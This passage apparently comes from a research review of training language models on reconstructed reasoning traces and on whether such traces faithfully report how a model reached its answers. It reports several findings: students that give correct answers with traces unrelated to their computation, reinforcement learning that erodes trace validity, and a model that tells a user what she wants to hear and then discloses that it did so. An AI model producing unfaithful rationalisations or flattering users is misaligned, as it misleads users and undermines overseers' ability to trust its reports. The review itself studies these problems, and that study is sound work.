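The teacher thus has much more influence over choices the student was already fairly likely to make than over choices that are likely only for a model that has seen the solution. Changing only this part of the training raised the average on the other tests from 43.8% to 52.4%, about the same as before training. Two further changes limited how far the student's predictions could move from those of a recent copy of itself and introduced a more elaborate method for updating the weights. With all three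 changes, the average reached 60.5%, and the model kept nearly all of its gain on familiar problems.

The standard method also made agreement between attempts less informative. Jukić and Titov sampled 16 answers per problem and checked how often the most common one was correct. Among problems where more than 60% of the answers agreed, accuracy under the standard method fell from 0.53 to 0.43 as agreement rose. With their method, accuracy rose from 0.60 to 0.89. A user who asks a model trained with the standard method several times and trusts a near-unanimous answer could therefore be misled.

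Jukić and Titov also report that fine-tuning on "privileged teacher traces" lowered the average on the other tests to 39.4%. Elsewhere they describe this training as imitating the solutions shown to the teacher, which the base model had written from the questions alone. If the model was trained on those solutions, the drop came from forward traces, which conflicts with Kim and colleagues' finding that such traces do little harm.

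### Solutions to other problems

The gains from self-distillation may depend less on the solution shown to the teacher than they seem to. Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, replaced that solution with a different problem and its solution, and told the teacher that this was neither a solution nor a hint for the current problem. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B in its non-thinking mode, in which it answers without first writing a long reasoning trace. HMMT is another mathematics competition.

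| What the teacher sees | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 28.5 | 21.0 | 11.8 |
| Solution to the same problem | 45.0 | 32.2 | 16.2 |
| Solution to a different problem | 55.8 | 42.9 | 25.6 |

The unrelated solution worked much better. The gap was narrower for the smaller models, but the unrelated solution was still ahead in five of six comparisons. A worked example may lead the teacher to reason more carefully, in a style the student can adopt without knowing the answer. The choice of example still matters, because physics problems lowered accuracy and often made the student repeat itself endlessly.

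In another control, the teacher saw only the problem, and Qwen3-4B's score on AIME 2024 fell from 23.2% to 1.2%. A teacher with the same input as the student should make the same predictions, so training should change almost nothing. The drop suggests that something else in the set-up, perhaps the wording of the teacher's prompt, had a large effect, and it could have affected the other comparisons too.

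Training can help even when the solution shown to the teacher is incorrect. In Radevski and colleagues' experiments, self-distillation raised Qwen3-4B's average by 1.95 points whether the teacher saw correct or incorrect attempts by the larger model. An incorrect attempt changed the teacher's predictions in nearly the same direction as a second correct one did, except near the final answer. But they trained on only the first 1,024 tokens of each response, and 69% of the responses reached that limit before stating an answer, so wrong answers had little chance to do harm.

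*Learning from Self-Generated Responses* (Pan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that needs no outside solutions. The teacher is given the student's own completed attempt, and attempts get more weight if the model rates them as reliable or was uncertain while generating them. This raised Qwen3-4B's average over eleven benchmarks from 61.6% to 70.5%. Self-distillation with supplied solutions reached 65.0%, and fine-tuning directly on those solutions lowered the average to 60.3%.

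These results weaken the case for showing a teacher the answer, but they apply only partly to reconstruction, because someone who wants a model to learn from a particular finished essay can't replace it with a different one. The results still suggest that a student may gain mainly from the style of reasoning in a rebuilt trace, and less from the trace's link to its answer.

### What separates gains from losses

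The student's starting ability makes a large difference. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review of self-distillation, reports that the same kind of visible information caused relative drops of up to 17% in the scores of thinking models but helped ordinary instruction-tuned ones. A model that already reasons at length can lose useful habits, while one that answers directly may benefit from almost any worked reasoning. Consistent with this, the students in Zhang and colleagues' experiments started without such habits and often gained from rebuilt traces.

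The amount of training may also decide whether a developer sees a gain or a loss. When Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B in its non-thinking mode with full solutions in view, its accuracy rose from 67% to 73% on AMC 2023 but fell from 25% to 23% on AIME 2024. The same model gained more than 16 points on AIME 2024 when Ichihara and colleagues followed the original recipe, which trains on only the start of each response and changes the model less at each step. When Kim and colleagues tried that recipe on Qwen3-1.7B, its scores improved at first and then steadily got worse.

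The damage also doesn't show when the model is tested on familiar types of problem. Earlier work had found that self-distillation improved chemistry scores while shortening the responses. Kim and colleagues point out that the chemistry dataset has only six main types of problem, which appear in both training and testing. When they trained on up to 128 mathematics problems, the model quickly did well on those problems with responses up to eight times shorter. But the fewer problems it had trained on, the more its scores fell on AIME 2024 and MATH500. A short, confident style fails when the student has to work out how to solve an unfamiliar type of problem.

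Giving the teacher more detail often makes results worse. *PreSO* (2026) found that short hints without the answer kept accuracy up during training, whereas full solutions steadily lowered it. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), accuracy was lower when the teacher saw the reasoning and the solution than when it saw the solution alone. The training objective can change this. In Jukić and Titov's experiments, the standard objective did harm even when the teacher saw only a small part of the solution, while their own method gave steadily better results as the teacher saw more. *Preference-Based Self-Distillation* (2026), which also replaces the standard objective, reports 77.3% on AIME 2024 when the teacher sees the reasoning and the answer, and 76.8% when it sees only the answer.

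The amount that visible information helps the teacher is a poor predictor of how much it helps the student. *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared 16 configurations of such information on tasks where a model acts over several steps. The useful ones produced strong corrections at the steps where the student went wrong. Rebuilt traces can't target those steps, because the reconstruction model never sees the student's attempt.

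For a developer who has finished answers but no reasoning, the risk of harm is therefore highest when the student model already reasons well, the training data is narrow, and the student will face unfamiliar problems with exact answers. The risk is lower when the student doesn't yet reason at length, or when requests are open-ended and have many acceptable replies. The evidence for open-ended requests is weaker, however, because it rests mostly on scores from judge models. None of these experiments compared a strong reasoning model fine-tuned on traces rebuilt from final write-ups alone with one trained on forward traces for the same mathematics problems. That comparison would show most directly how much harm comes from writing the traces with the answer already known.

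## What does a model trained on rebuilt traces learn to say about its reasoning?

Suppose a student model trained on rebuilt traces gets a new triangle problem, with legs of 57 cm and 176 cm, and writes:

> Hmm, I need the third side. The squares add up to 34,225, so it is 185 cm. Wait, is that longer than both legs? Yes. The perimeter is 418 cm.

A model can learn a procedure, a style, or how to report its own computation accurately, and it can learn any one of these without the others. The student may have learned a procedure that gives the right answer for triangles it has never seen. It may have learned a style, putting "hmm" and "wait" where a thoughtful person might. It may also have learned to report its own computation accurately, in which case the check it describes could have changed the answer.

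Supervised fine-tuning treats procedure and style alike, raising the probability of a word like "Wait" in the same way as that of a number like "185". The student learns to reproduce a text that another model wrote about an answer it was given. Training doesn't reward accurate reporting, because nothing in it compares that text with what the student computes. If the student's reports are accurate, this is a by-product, most likely on problems it can't solve without writing the steps.

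### Can a scripted doubt do any work?

The REER prompts asked for a hesitant style, with phrases like "hmm" and "wait", and DeepWriter, the student trained on the resulting traces, learned to write that way. Wang and colleagues compared it with a second student, whose traces came from prompts without that request. They counted the 50 most common reasoning phrases in each model's output, counting each phrase at most once per response. DeepWriter used a wide range of phrases, with "let me think", "maybe", "hmm" and "wait" among the prominent ones. The other student relied heavily on a few, such as "first", "next" and "goal is to".

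The request also affected the scores. The table shows WritingBench's field of literature and arts separately from the average of its other five fields.

| Training data | Literature and arts | Other five fields | HelloBench B | LongBench-Write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 70.57 | 72.09 | 87.48 | 91.28 |
| No request for reflective phrases | 62.04 | 70.74 | 82.80 | 86.97 |

| No texts on literature, arts or ordinary life | 69.80 | 71.04 | 85.32 | 88.82 |

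Wang and colleagues conclude that markers of reflection are particularly valuable for artistic writing. Leaving out these phrases lowered the literary writing score by 8.5 points, a strangely large drop given that leaving out the literary training texts lowered it far less. Some of the drop may be noise, since each configuration has only one score. A reconstruction model that doesn't have to write "Hmm, maybe I can..." will probably also propose fewer alternatives, so the missing phrases may not explain the whole drop.

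A model trained on staged doubts could still learn to revise its work when it writes a doubt of its own. In one of DeepWriter's plans for a fantasy story, the model outlines a plot, writes "Wait, that's a bit too straightforward", and adds twists and a subplot. Once the model has written that sentence, it affects what the model writes next. If a change of plan usually follows such sentences in the training traces, the model will tend to change its plan too, and the story may improve.

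The doubt is useful in this way only if deleting it changes what follows. It reflects the plan's quality only if it also appears more often after weak plans than after strong ones. A student that writes "too straightforward" after every first outline would pass the deletion test, but the remark would carry no information about the outline. Wang and colleagues count phrases and don't test either condition.

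Studies of ordinary distillation give mixed evidence on whether students learn more than how to imitate their teacher's text. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) reports that students reproduce the teacher's long traces statistically without acquiring the policy that decides when length is needed. In *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), however, training a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on its teacher's traces increased the overlap between the sentences on which the two models concentrated their attention. This was a first check on 128 traces, and shared attention doesn't establish that the two models use those sentences in the same way.

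### Traces that help despite being wrong

If student models learned mainly from the meaning of a trace, training on bad reasoning should make them worse. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Shape of Thought*. They sampled 64 solutions per training problem from a larger model, Gemma-2-27B-IT, and sorted them by whether the final answer was right. They then trained smaller models on solutions with right answers, solutions with wrong answers, or solutions written by people. The tasks included MBPP, a set of short programming problems, and Countdown, in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target.

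| Student and test | Human-written solutions | Model-written, right answer | Model-written, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, MATH500 | 17% | 23% | 19% |
| Gemma-2-2B, GSM8K | 29% | 38% | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 39% | 58% | 59% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MBPP | 40% | 49% | 43% |
| Gemma-2-2B, Countdown | – | 36% | 16% |

These student models scored higher after training on solutions that all ended in a wrong answer than after training on correct human solutions. The scores are the best reached at any point in training, so small differences are unreliable. The gaps on GSM8K are too large to dismiss, although each student there trained on only 594 examples.

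Chandra and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the student learns more easily from model-written text because it is closer to what the student would write itself. To test this, they had the larger model paraphrase the human solutions without adding anything. Training on the paraphrases instead of the originals raised the MATH500 score from 17% to 20% for Gemma-2-2B and from 30% to 37% for Gemma-2-9B.

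The other explanation is that a wrong final answer often follows mostly sound steps. The researchers read ten Gemma solutions with wrong answers and ten with right answers. Six of the wrong-answer solutions had only minor faults, while four of the right-answer solutions were fundamentally flawed. In one of the flawed solutions, a student must choose a programme of four courses from English, algebra, geometry, history, art and Latin, including English and at least one mathematics course. The model counts the three programmes that contain both algebra and geometry, counts the same three twice more under other descriptions, and adds 3 + 3 + 3 to get 9, which happens to be correct.

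When Chandra and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B only on solutions with invented formulas and false lemmas, its accuracy fell from 12% before training to 8%. When such solutions made up a quarter of the training set and the rest were correct, it scored 18%. So the content of a trace does matter in natural-language mathematics, but the final answer is a poor guide to its quality.

### Searching the wrong maze

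Natural-language solutions are hard to check step by step, so *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) used mazes. The researchers trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through 30-by-30 grids. Each training trace came from A*, a standard search algorithm, and listed the cells the algorithm examined, with the length of the path to each and an estimate of the distance left. A program can replay the trace and flag any step that enters a wall or jumps to a cell that isn't adjacent.

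They also made a swapped dataset, which kept each maze's correct path but paired it with the trace for a different maze. The table shows the share of paths that were correct and, for familiar mazes, how many of those correct paths came with a valid trace. The cave-like mazes, with open chambers and looping corridors, were unlike either training set.

| Training mazes | Traces | Familiar mazes | Valid traces | Cave-like mazes |
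|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | None | 10.0% | – | 0.1% |
| Without loops | Correct | 79.9% | 97.7% | 0.0% |
| Without loops | Swapped | 83.3% | 0% | 11.7% |
| Random walls | Correct | 56.2% | 81.1% | 62.1% |
| Random walls | Swapped | 89.1% | 0% | 95.4% |

The students trained on swapped traces learned to write a search unrelated to the maze they were given, yet they gave the correct path at least as often as the others. Another model was trained on correct traces from mazes without loops, then tested on problems that needed longer searches than any in its training data. On the longest of these problems, only 51.8% of its correct paths came with a valid trace.

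Accuracy fell when only some of the traces were swapped, then recovered as the share of swapped traces grew. Valmeekam and colleagues infer that consistency in the traces matters more than correctness. This is possibly because a student trained only on swapped traces learns to ignore their content when it writes the path, while a student trained on a mixture can't distinguish the traces it should use from those it should ignore.

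This result doesn't hold for the word problems of Puduppully and colleagues, where a model trained on unrelated traces did little better on the longest problems than always guessing zero. Perhaps a model can find a path through a maze internally if it has enough extra tokens to compute with, but has to write down intermediate quantities to solve a long word problem.

In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) ran a similar test on questions about a given text. One set of questions, CoTemp QA, includes questions such as which employer someone worked for while also working at a certain university. The correct trace names the type of time relation and quotes the relevant fact. The incorrect trace names the wrong type and quotes an irrelevant fact, but is still followed by the right answer.

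| Student and test | Answers only | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, CoTemp QA | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, CoTemp QA | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CoTemp QA | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MARCO (web searches) | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MARCO (web searches) | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |

On CoTemp QA, both small models did better when trained on incorrect traces than on correct ones, but the larger model did not. On MARCO, correct traces gave better results. These results show that a correct answer after a trace is weak evidence that the student used the trace. They don't support a general rule that false traces are harmless.

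### What a reader can take from a student's trace

If a student model gives the correct path through a maze but its trace searches a different maze, it can't have found the path by following that search. Writing the trace may have given the model room to compute, but the trace is a false explanation of the path. In the maze experiment, a program can detect this by replaying the steps. Nobody can do that when a student writes plausible English about a legal case or a short story, so a similar mismatch could go unnoticed.

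Putting the trace before the answer doesn't solve the problem, because the swapped traces also came before the answer. *SCOTT* (2023), an early method for distilling reasoning, has the student write its reasoning first, on the grounds that reasoning written after the answer can't affect it.

Readers' impressions don't help much either. Bhambri and colleagues asked 100 people to rate traces for CoTemp QA, with 25 people rating each of four kinds. On whether the reasoning helped them understand why the model reached its conclusion, DeepSeek-R1's own traces scored 3.31 out of 5, explanations of those traces that GPT-4o-mini wrote afterwards scored 4.29, and short rule-based traces scored 4.86. But GPT-4o-mini hadn't answered the questions, and a set of rules had produced the best-rated traces. The participants could judge only how clear the text was. Most of the models tested were most accurate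 when trained on R1's traces, which people found the hardest to follow.

The same applies to traces that developers have cleaned up. Peng and colleagues warn in their impact statement that people could misuse their methods and metrics to make explanations seem more reliable than they are.

### Forward and rebuilt traces side by side

The most direct way to measure how rebuilt traces affect faithfulness would be to train two student models on the same questions and answers, one with forward traces and one with rebuilt traces, and give both the same faithfulness tests. No published study appears to have done this, though two experiments come close.

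*Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) changed only whether the model writing the traces could see the answer. When it could, the student trained on those traces scored 16.2 points lower on MATH-500. Most of the drop came from traces that stated the known answer early instead of deriving it. Telling the model to derive the answer first recovered about two thirds of the loss. Students trained on forward traces scored 95.1, almost the same as their 95.2 before training. This is much stronger evidence that the visible answer causes harm than the comparisons in the previous section, but the paper reports accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the students' traces became less faithful.

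*JPO* (2026), a method for predicting criminal judgments, comes closer to measuring faithfulness. The teacher model saw both the case and the real judgment. With an unconstrained prompt, it wrote explanations that started from the verdict, so the researchers wrote another prompt that made it reason forward from the facts. They trained a student model on each kind of explanation. Legal experts then changed one decisive fact, such as the quantity of drugs, in each of 500 test cases and checked whether each student's cited law, charge or sentence changed as the law requires. The student trained on explanations that reasoned forward did markedly better.

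However, both teachers saw the judgment, so the experiment compares two styles of rebuilt trace. The test also covers only the student's verdicts, so a model could correctly raise the sentence when the quantity goes up and still give a false reason for doing so.

### Faithfulness under fine-tuning and preference training

Developers can also train for faithfulness directly, but early results were mixed. *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) fine-tuned two models on traces selected for faithfulness. Some selection methods made GPT-3.5 Turbo more faithful but left Llama-3-8B less faithful than the baseline. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, faithfulness rose but accuracy fell by about 20%.

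The effect of training on explanations may depend on whose answer they explain. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) trained models on explanations built around their own predictions. For a 13-billion-parameter model, faithfulness scores rose by 0.115, 0.094 and 0.292 on three styles of explanation. Training on the correct labels often raised the scores by less than 0.01 or lowered them. This is a reason to expect little improvement from rebuilt traces, which usually explain someone else's answer, but the evidence is indirect because the models trained on correct labels saw no explanations.

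*Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic comparison of metrics. They sampled several traces per question from three small models, scored them with one faithfulness test, and trained each model on the results. One version used fine-tuning on the best-scoring trace, and the other used preference training, which also makes the worst-scoring trace less probable. They then applied the other tests to see whether the gain carried over.

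Preference training produced an average gain of 0.020 across all tests, compared with 0.013 for fine-tuning. Showing a model examples to avoid as well as faithful traces therefore helped more than showing it faithful traces alone. Ordinary training on rebuilt traces doesn't include examples to avoid.

The gains did not always carry over. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B on science questions after preference training. The first three scores measure how much the answer's probability drops when the researchers cut the trace short, insert a mistake, or replace the trace with meaningless symbols. A larger drop counts as more faithful. When they paraphrase the trace, the probability should ideally stay the same.

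| Trained to improve | Cut short | Mistake | Symbols | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 0.121 | 0.097 | 0.155 | −0.022 |
| Cut short | 0.148 | 0.122 | 0.154 | −0.004 |
| Mistake | 0.119 | 0.191 | 0.163 | −0.038 |
| Symbols | 0.167 | 0.138 | 0.179 | −0.011 |
| Cut short and symbols, merged | 0.376 | 0.226 | 0.380 | −0.040 |

The model in the last row combines the weight changes of two trained models. Its answers depend far more on the trace than the original model's do, but are also more affected by harmless rewording. Across all models and both datasets, training on the mistake test made the paraphrase result worse in 8 of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues suggest that the two tests conflict, because a model does well on the mistake test when its answer is sensitive to changes in the text and on the paraphrase test when its answer is stable.

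Training on the unlearning test, which Zaman and Srivastava also used, transferred more reliably to other tests. It improved the text-based scores in 24 of 30 cases on the science questions and in 23 of 25 on a logic test.

It is less clear whether any of these models became more faithful, in the sense of accurately reporting their computation. One example question states that rest is good for health and asks which option is a good strategy for health. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B chose a spa trip but wrote that spas might not improve health. After training, it chose the same option and cited the fact about rest. The new trace fits the answer better, but there is no evidence that it more accurately describes how the model chose. Angdembay and colleagues also found that a test based on removing steps gave higher scores to traces that experts had labelled post-hoc. Training towards a similar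 score might therefore produce rationalisations that fit the answers more closely.

### Reinforcement learning rewards the answer

Reinforcement learning usually rewards only the final answer, so the trace can become invalid. Valmeekam and colleagues applied GRPO to their maze models. The model trained on correct traces of mazes with random walls improved from 56.2% to 89.1% accuracy on such mazes, but the share of its correct paths with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. For the model trained on mazes without loops, that share rose slightly on such mazes, from 97.1% to 98.2%. The model trained on swapped traces of the same mazes reached 99.5% accuracy, but none of its correct answers had a valid trace.

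Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, found a similar drift in models that answer questions about images. Accuracy rose during reinforcement learning, but the final answer more often contradicted the trace. In another test, the researchers started the model's trace with a false statement about the image. The models that kept the most correct answers were also the least consistent, because they continued the false reasoning and then gave a correct answer that evidently came from something other than the trace.

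Zhao and colleagues state clearly that by "faithfulness" they mean only that the trace and the answer agree. Many papers measure something similar. *Honest Students from Untrusted Teachers* (2022) counts its students as honest because their reasoning implied their own answers more often than the teacher's did, at 64% against 47% on one dataset. Agreement is easier to achieve than accuracy about the evidence. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) reports that sampled explanations agreed with the model's decision in 98–100% of cases but were grounded in the image in only 80–86%.

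In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, adding agreement between traces and answers to the reward restored that agreement. But when the training also included misleading captions and traces, the models could collapse into relying on shortcuts.

A reward can also discourage a model from continuing to write after it has settled on an answer. *Drop the Act* (2026) uses a probe to detect when the model has committed to an answer, and filters the training examples accordingly. The amount of text written after that point fell by 11% to 100% across four subject areas. Rewarding brevity alone did not have the same effect, and on a coding benchmark it made the traces more performative. The method removes text that comes too late to affect the answer, but it doesn't check whether the remaining text is true.

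### Rewarding traces that predict behaviour

A different approach is to ask what an accurate report would allow a reader to do. If a model explains correctly why it chose B, someone who reads the explanation should be able to predict what it would choose if the question were slightly different. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, turn this into a training method:

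1. **Pair.** Take a question with two answer options and add a cue, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". The plain question is the counterfactual.
2. **Answer.** Let the model reason and answer both versions.
3. **Predict.** Show another model, the simulator, the cued question with the model's trace and answer. It has to predict the model's answer to the plain question. If it succeeds, the trace counts as faithful.
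4. **Rewrite.** If it fails, have the original model rewrite its trace to say what influenced it. Try up to ten times, until the simulator predicts correctly.
5. **Train.** Make the faithful traces more probable and the unfaithful ones less probable, then repeat the process for up to six rounds.

Suppose the model answers B with the cue and A without it. If its trace argues for B and never mentions the professor, the simulator will wrongly predict that the model answers B without the cue. If the trace says that the evidence favours A but that the model defers to the professor, the simulator will correctly predict A. The model can't succeed by always claiming deference, because that claim will make the simulator predict wrongly when the model would have chosen B anyway.

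The rewritten traces are also rebuilt traces. They differ from those of Nanbeige or REER because the researchers observed how the model answers without the cue and kept only traces that lead to a correct prediction of that answer.

Hase and Potts score cue detection with the geometric mean of two rates, the share of influenced answers that the simulator flags and the share of uninfluenced answers that it does not flag. A model would score near zero if it either never reported a cue's influence or always did. Training raised this score for gpt-oss-120b by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. On SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator flagged 12% of influenced answers before training and 87% after, with fewer than 3% false alarms. When the simulator was given only the answers, its performance was about the same before and after training, so the improvement came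 from the traces.

In one example, a woman asked whether it was wrong to eat the doughnut her husband was saving, and added that she thought it wasn't. Before training, the model called the act minor and agreed with her. After training, it wrote that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate and that it would normally say she was wrong, but then added, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective". It still gave her the answer she wanted. The method trains a model to disclose such influences and doesn't try to remove them.

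Even with the best of several prompts, which described the whole test, Qwen3-235B scored 25 points below the trained version. Rewriting traces also beat plain reinforcement learning with the same reward. It reached a score of 78% in two hours instead of more than ten, and scored 81% against 67% on cues that weren't in the training data. Rewriting didn't make the traces longer, and accuracy usually fell by 1 to 2 points.

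The method worked much less well for cues that argue against an option, such as a fake code comment marking it as incorrect. The score for these rose only from 53% to 57%, while the score for cues in favour of an option rose from 34% to 72%. Hase and Potts also tried more general counterfactuals, in which a model writes a related question or inverts the original one. The simulator's accuracy on these rose by about 2 points, and on two of four datasets the gain came from the model's answers becoming more predictable, not from the trace. On MMLU, accuracy didn't rise. Training on cues did not carry over to general counterfactuals.

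A trace can predict a model's behaviour without describing the mechanism behind it. A model might learn that it usually defers to professors on questions that are hard for it. Whenever a professor appears alongside such a question, it might then write that it deferred. The simulator would often predict correctly, and a user would be better informed than before. But the statement could come from a learned rule about when to report deferring, rather than from whatever changed this particular answer.

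Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, place such methods in a broader class that they call self-consistency objectives. Ordinary training scores each response separately. A self-consistency objective scores related responses together:

E[φ(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂)]

Here x₁ and x₂ are two inputs, y₁ and y₂ are the model's responses, and φ might be 0 if the responses are consistent and −1 if they aren't. For a self-description, one response could be "I would answer A without the professor's opinion" and the other could be the model's actual answer to the question without that opinion.

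This score can improve if the model changes its description to match its behaviour, or its behaviour to match its description. Pres and colleagues see uses for both, and regard the latter as a route to self-improvement. But a change in behaviour can make the description true without making the model better at describing itself, which is a problem for someone who wants to know how it reached an answer. Hase and Potts guard against this by also training on the model's own answers to many of the plain questions, which keeps its behaviour roughly steady while the traces change.

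## Can rebuilt reasoning be tied to something that can be checked?

Hase and Potts could test a trace because, besides the question and the answer, they had seen how the model answers without the cue. Most rebuilt traces lack such evidence. An answer of 30 cm fits the derivation with Pythagoras, the trace that works backwards from 30, and the trace that mistakenly calculates the area. Developers can rule out some possible traces if they also have a program's log, a record of a search, the files of a finished project or a list of actions. Each of these determines part of the trace, and a model invents the rest.

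### Program execution

Thakur, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Verifiable Chain of Thoughts from Exection-Traces*, turn program logs into reasoning about what code does. A tool runs a Python function and logs the lines in the order they ran, each change to a variable, and the returned value. A language model then narrates the log in plain English.

Suppose a function takes the legs of a right triangle, stores the square root of the summed squares as c, and returns the perimeter. For legs of 5 and 12, the log contains c = 13 and a returned value of 30. If the narrator writes that c is 14, comparing that with the log reveals the error. But the log can't be used to check a claim that the programmer chose this formula because the triangle is right-angled, since it records only what the program did.

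Thakur and colleagues call their traces "verifiable by design", but their pipeline adds the narrations to the training set without checking them against the log. The accuracy of the traces therefore depends on the narrator copying the log correctly.

The training data also includes reasoning from a function's output back to its input. For this, the narrator is prompted to explain how the output "could only have been reached" from the input in the log. Often that isn't true, because other inputs give the same output. For example, a right triangle with legs of 7.5 and 10 also has a perimeter of 30. The program never ran backwards, so the narrator has to invent the deduction already knowing its conclusion, like any other reconstruction model.

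The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on tests that ask for a program's output or for an input that would produce a given output.

| Training data | LiveCodeBench (output) | CruxEval (output) | CruxEval (input) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3 | 45.3 | 47.5 |
| Questions and answers only | 52.7 | 50.2 | 51.3 |
| Reasoning written without a log | 59.3 | 54.1 | 55.7 |
| Narrated logs, both directions | 68.2 | 59.7 | 61.9 |

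Training on narrated logs gave scores 6 to 9 points higher than training on reasoning written without a log, but the two datasets also differ in another way. For the narrated logs, Thakur and colleagues ran several candidate programs against many tests and kept a program from the group that agreed best. For the other dataset, they used a language model as judge. They describe a version that keeps the logs but uses only one program and one test, which would help to separate the two effects, but they don't include it in their results table.

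The backward deductions were less useful than the forward narration. Training on them alone gave slightly better input prediction than training on forward narration alone (61.2 against 59.8), but much worse output prediction on CruxEval (50.4 against 57.5).

*Code Execution as Grounded Supervision for LLM Reasoning* (2025) also has a model translate logs into prose, because raw logs look so unlike ordinary reasoning that training on them could damage other skills. *ExecVerify* (2026) skips the translation and turns the log into questions about the program's control flow and data, then rewards the model for each correct answer during reinforcement learning.

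Ordinary written reasoning has no execution log. *VeryTrace* (2026) has a model translate it into a small formal language, in which each step lists the earlier steps it depends on and a program can run the calculations. This checks the translation, so an error in the original could go unnoticed if the model corrects it while translating.

Checking dependencies matters because a step can reach the correct value using the wrong quantity. In one of the word problems that Puduppully and colleagues use, each salt marsh has 21 manatees and each manatee has 21 salivary glands. Counting a manatee's organs means adding its glands to another organ count. A trace that instead adds the number of manatees gets the same result, but their program rejects it for using the wrong quantity. The program doesn't check whether a step adds or multiplies, so a trace can pass and still end in a wrong answer.

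### Search records

In chess, a developer can record which moves a model considered. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small models on human games and then taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. The traces contain only moves, no prose. Their construction has four steps:

1. A model with 200 million parameters samples eight first moves for a puzzle. From each, it samples about eight continuations, averaging five moves.
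2. A program discards illegal moves and merges continuations that start the same way into a tree.
3. The program writes out the tree branch by branch, completing one branch before it starts the next.
4. A verifier, such as the chess engine Stockfish, picks the best continuation, which follows the trace as the answer.

A model sampled these moves, but the program arranged them. The model sampled the lines separately and never compared them, although the finished text reads as if a player tried one line, gave up on it and turned to another. The verifier selects the answer, and the trace contains no reason for that choice.

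Larger models trained on these traces were more likely to solve a puzzle at least once in 16 attempts than models trained on answers alone, but less likely to solve it in a single attempt. This is consistent with the content of the traces, which list many candidate moves but give no example of judging between them. Shen and colleagues suggest two other causes. One is that the model has to predict the opponent's replies, and its single-attempt score rose when they replaced its predictions with the real replies. The other is that the answer makes up only a small share of the training tokens.

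A fuller record of a search isn't necessarily better training material. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) built a program on top of Stockfish that explores lines of play, evaluates the resulting positions, discards poor moves and describes the process in stock phrases. The descriptions contain no false statements about the board and include the reasons for each choice. But training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them was harmful, possibly because they contained little useful chess content relative to the number of easily memorised phrases.

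They also gave language models a move and the engine's best continuation, and had them explain how the move would play out. Students trained on these explanations did worse than students trained on filtered forward traces. The best training data had almost no prose. One dataset contained only the best move for each position, and the other contained the best line of four to six half-moves with a valuation. After reinforcement learning, the model trained on whole lines wrote reasoning that matched the move it chose, but the model trained on single moves did not.

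### Software repositories

A finished software project is a detailed record of the result but contains much less information about how it was built. In *Understanding by Reconstruction*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a model the contents of about 300,000 GitHub repositories and had it write an account of how AI agents might have built each one. In these accounts, a main agent plans the project and sub-agents write the files. Wherever an agent opens or writes a file, a program inserts that file's real contents.

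The code and the links between files are therefore real, but the model invents the original request, the plan, the thoughts, the order of work and the decisions to consult particular files. In a calculator example, the main agent decides to create the file of arithmetic operations first because the main script depends on it. The dependency is real, but a programmer could just as well have written the main script first and filled in the operations later. Each file also appears in its final form on the first attempt, so the account leaves out the debugging that Zeng and colleagues hope to recover.

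They then refined the thoughts with a search like REER's, keeping a new version if it made the real code more predictable. To test the data, they continued training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 20 billion tokens and varied 12% of the mixture:

| Variable part of the training data | HumanEval (coding) | GSM8K (mathematics) | APTBench (agent skills) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw repositories | 34.76 | 61.94 | 29.02 |
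| Reconstructed accounts | 36.59 | 61.94 | 30.10 |
| Reconstructed accounts after the search | 37.20 | 60.96 | 29.65 |

The gains are small. On HumanEval, the first and last rows differ by four of 164 problems. The search lowered two of the three scores, which suggests that making the code more predictable doesn't reliably make the reasoning more useful.

### Agent demonstrations

A recording of an agent at work preserves the order of its actions, which a finished repository does not. But it does little to constrain the rebuilt reasoning, because an agent could make the same click for many reasons.

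Pesaran Zadeh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *WEASEL*, train agents to use websites from such recordings. Each step includes the goal, the page, the history and the next action. Recordings can run to 45 steps and include detours and mistakes, so Weasel first selects a fixed number of steps that maximises

Σ Φ(j) over the selected steps + λ × Σ D(i, j) over the selected pairs

Φ(j) measures how close in meaning the page at step j is to the goal. D(i, j) measures how much steps i and j differ, using either their pages or their reasoning and actions, whichever differ more. The weight λ is 1.

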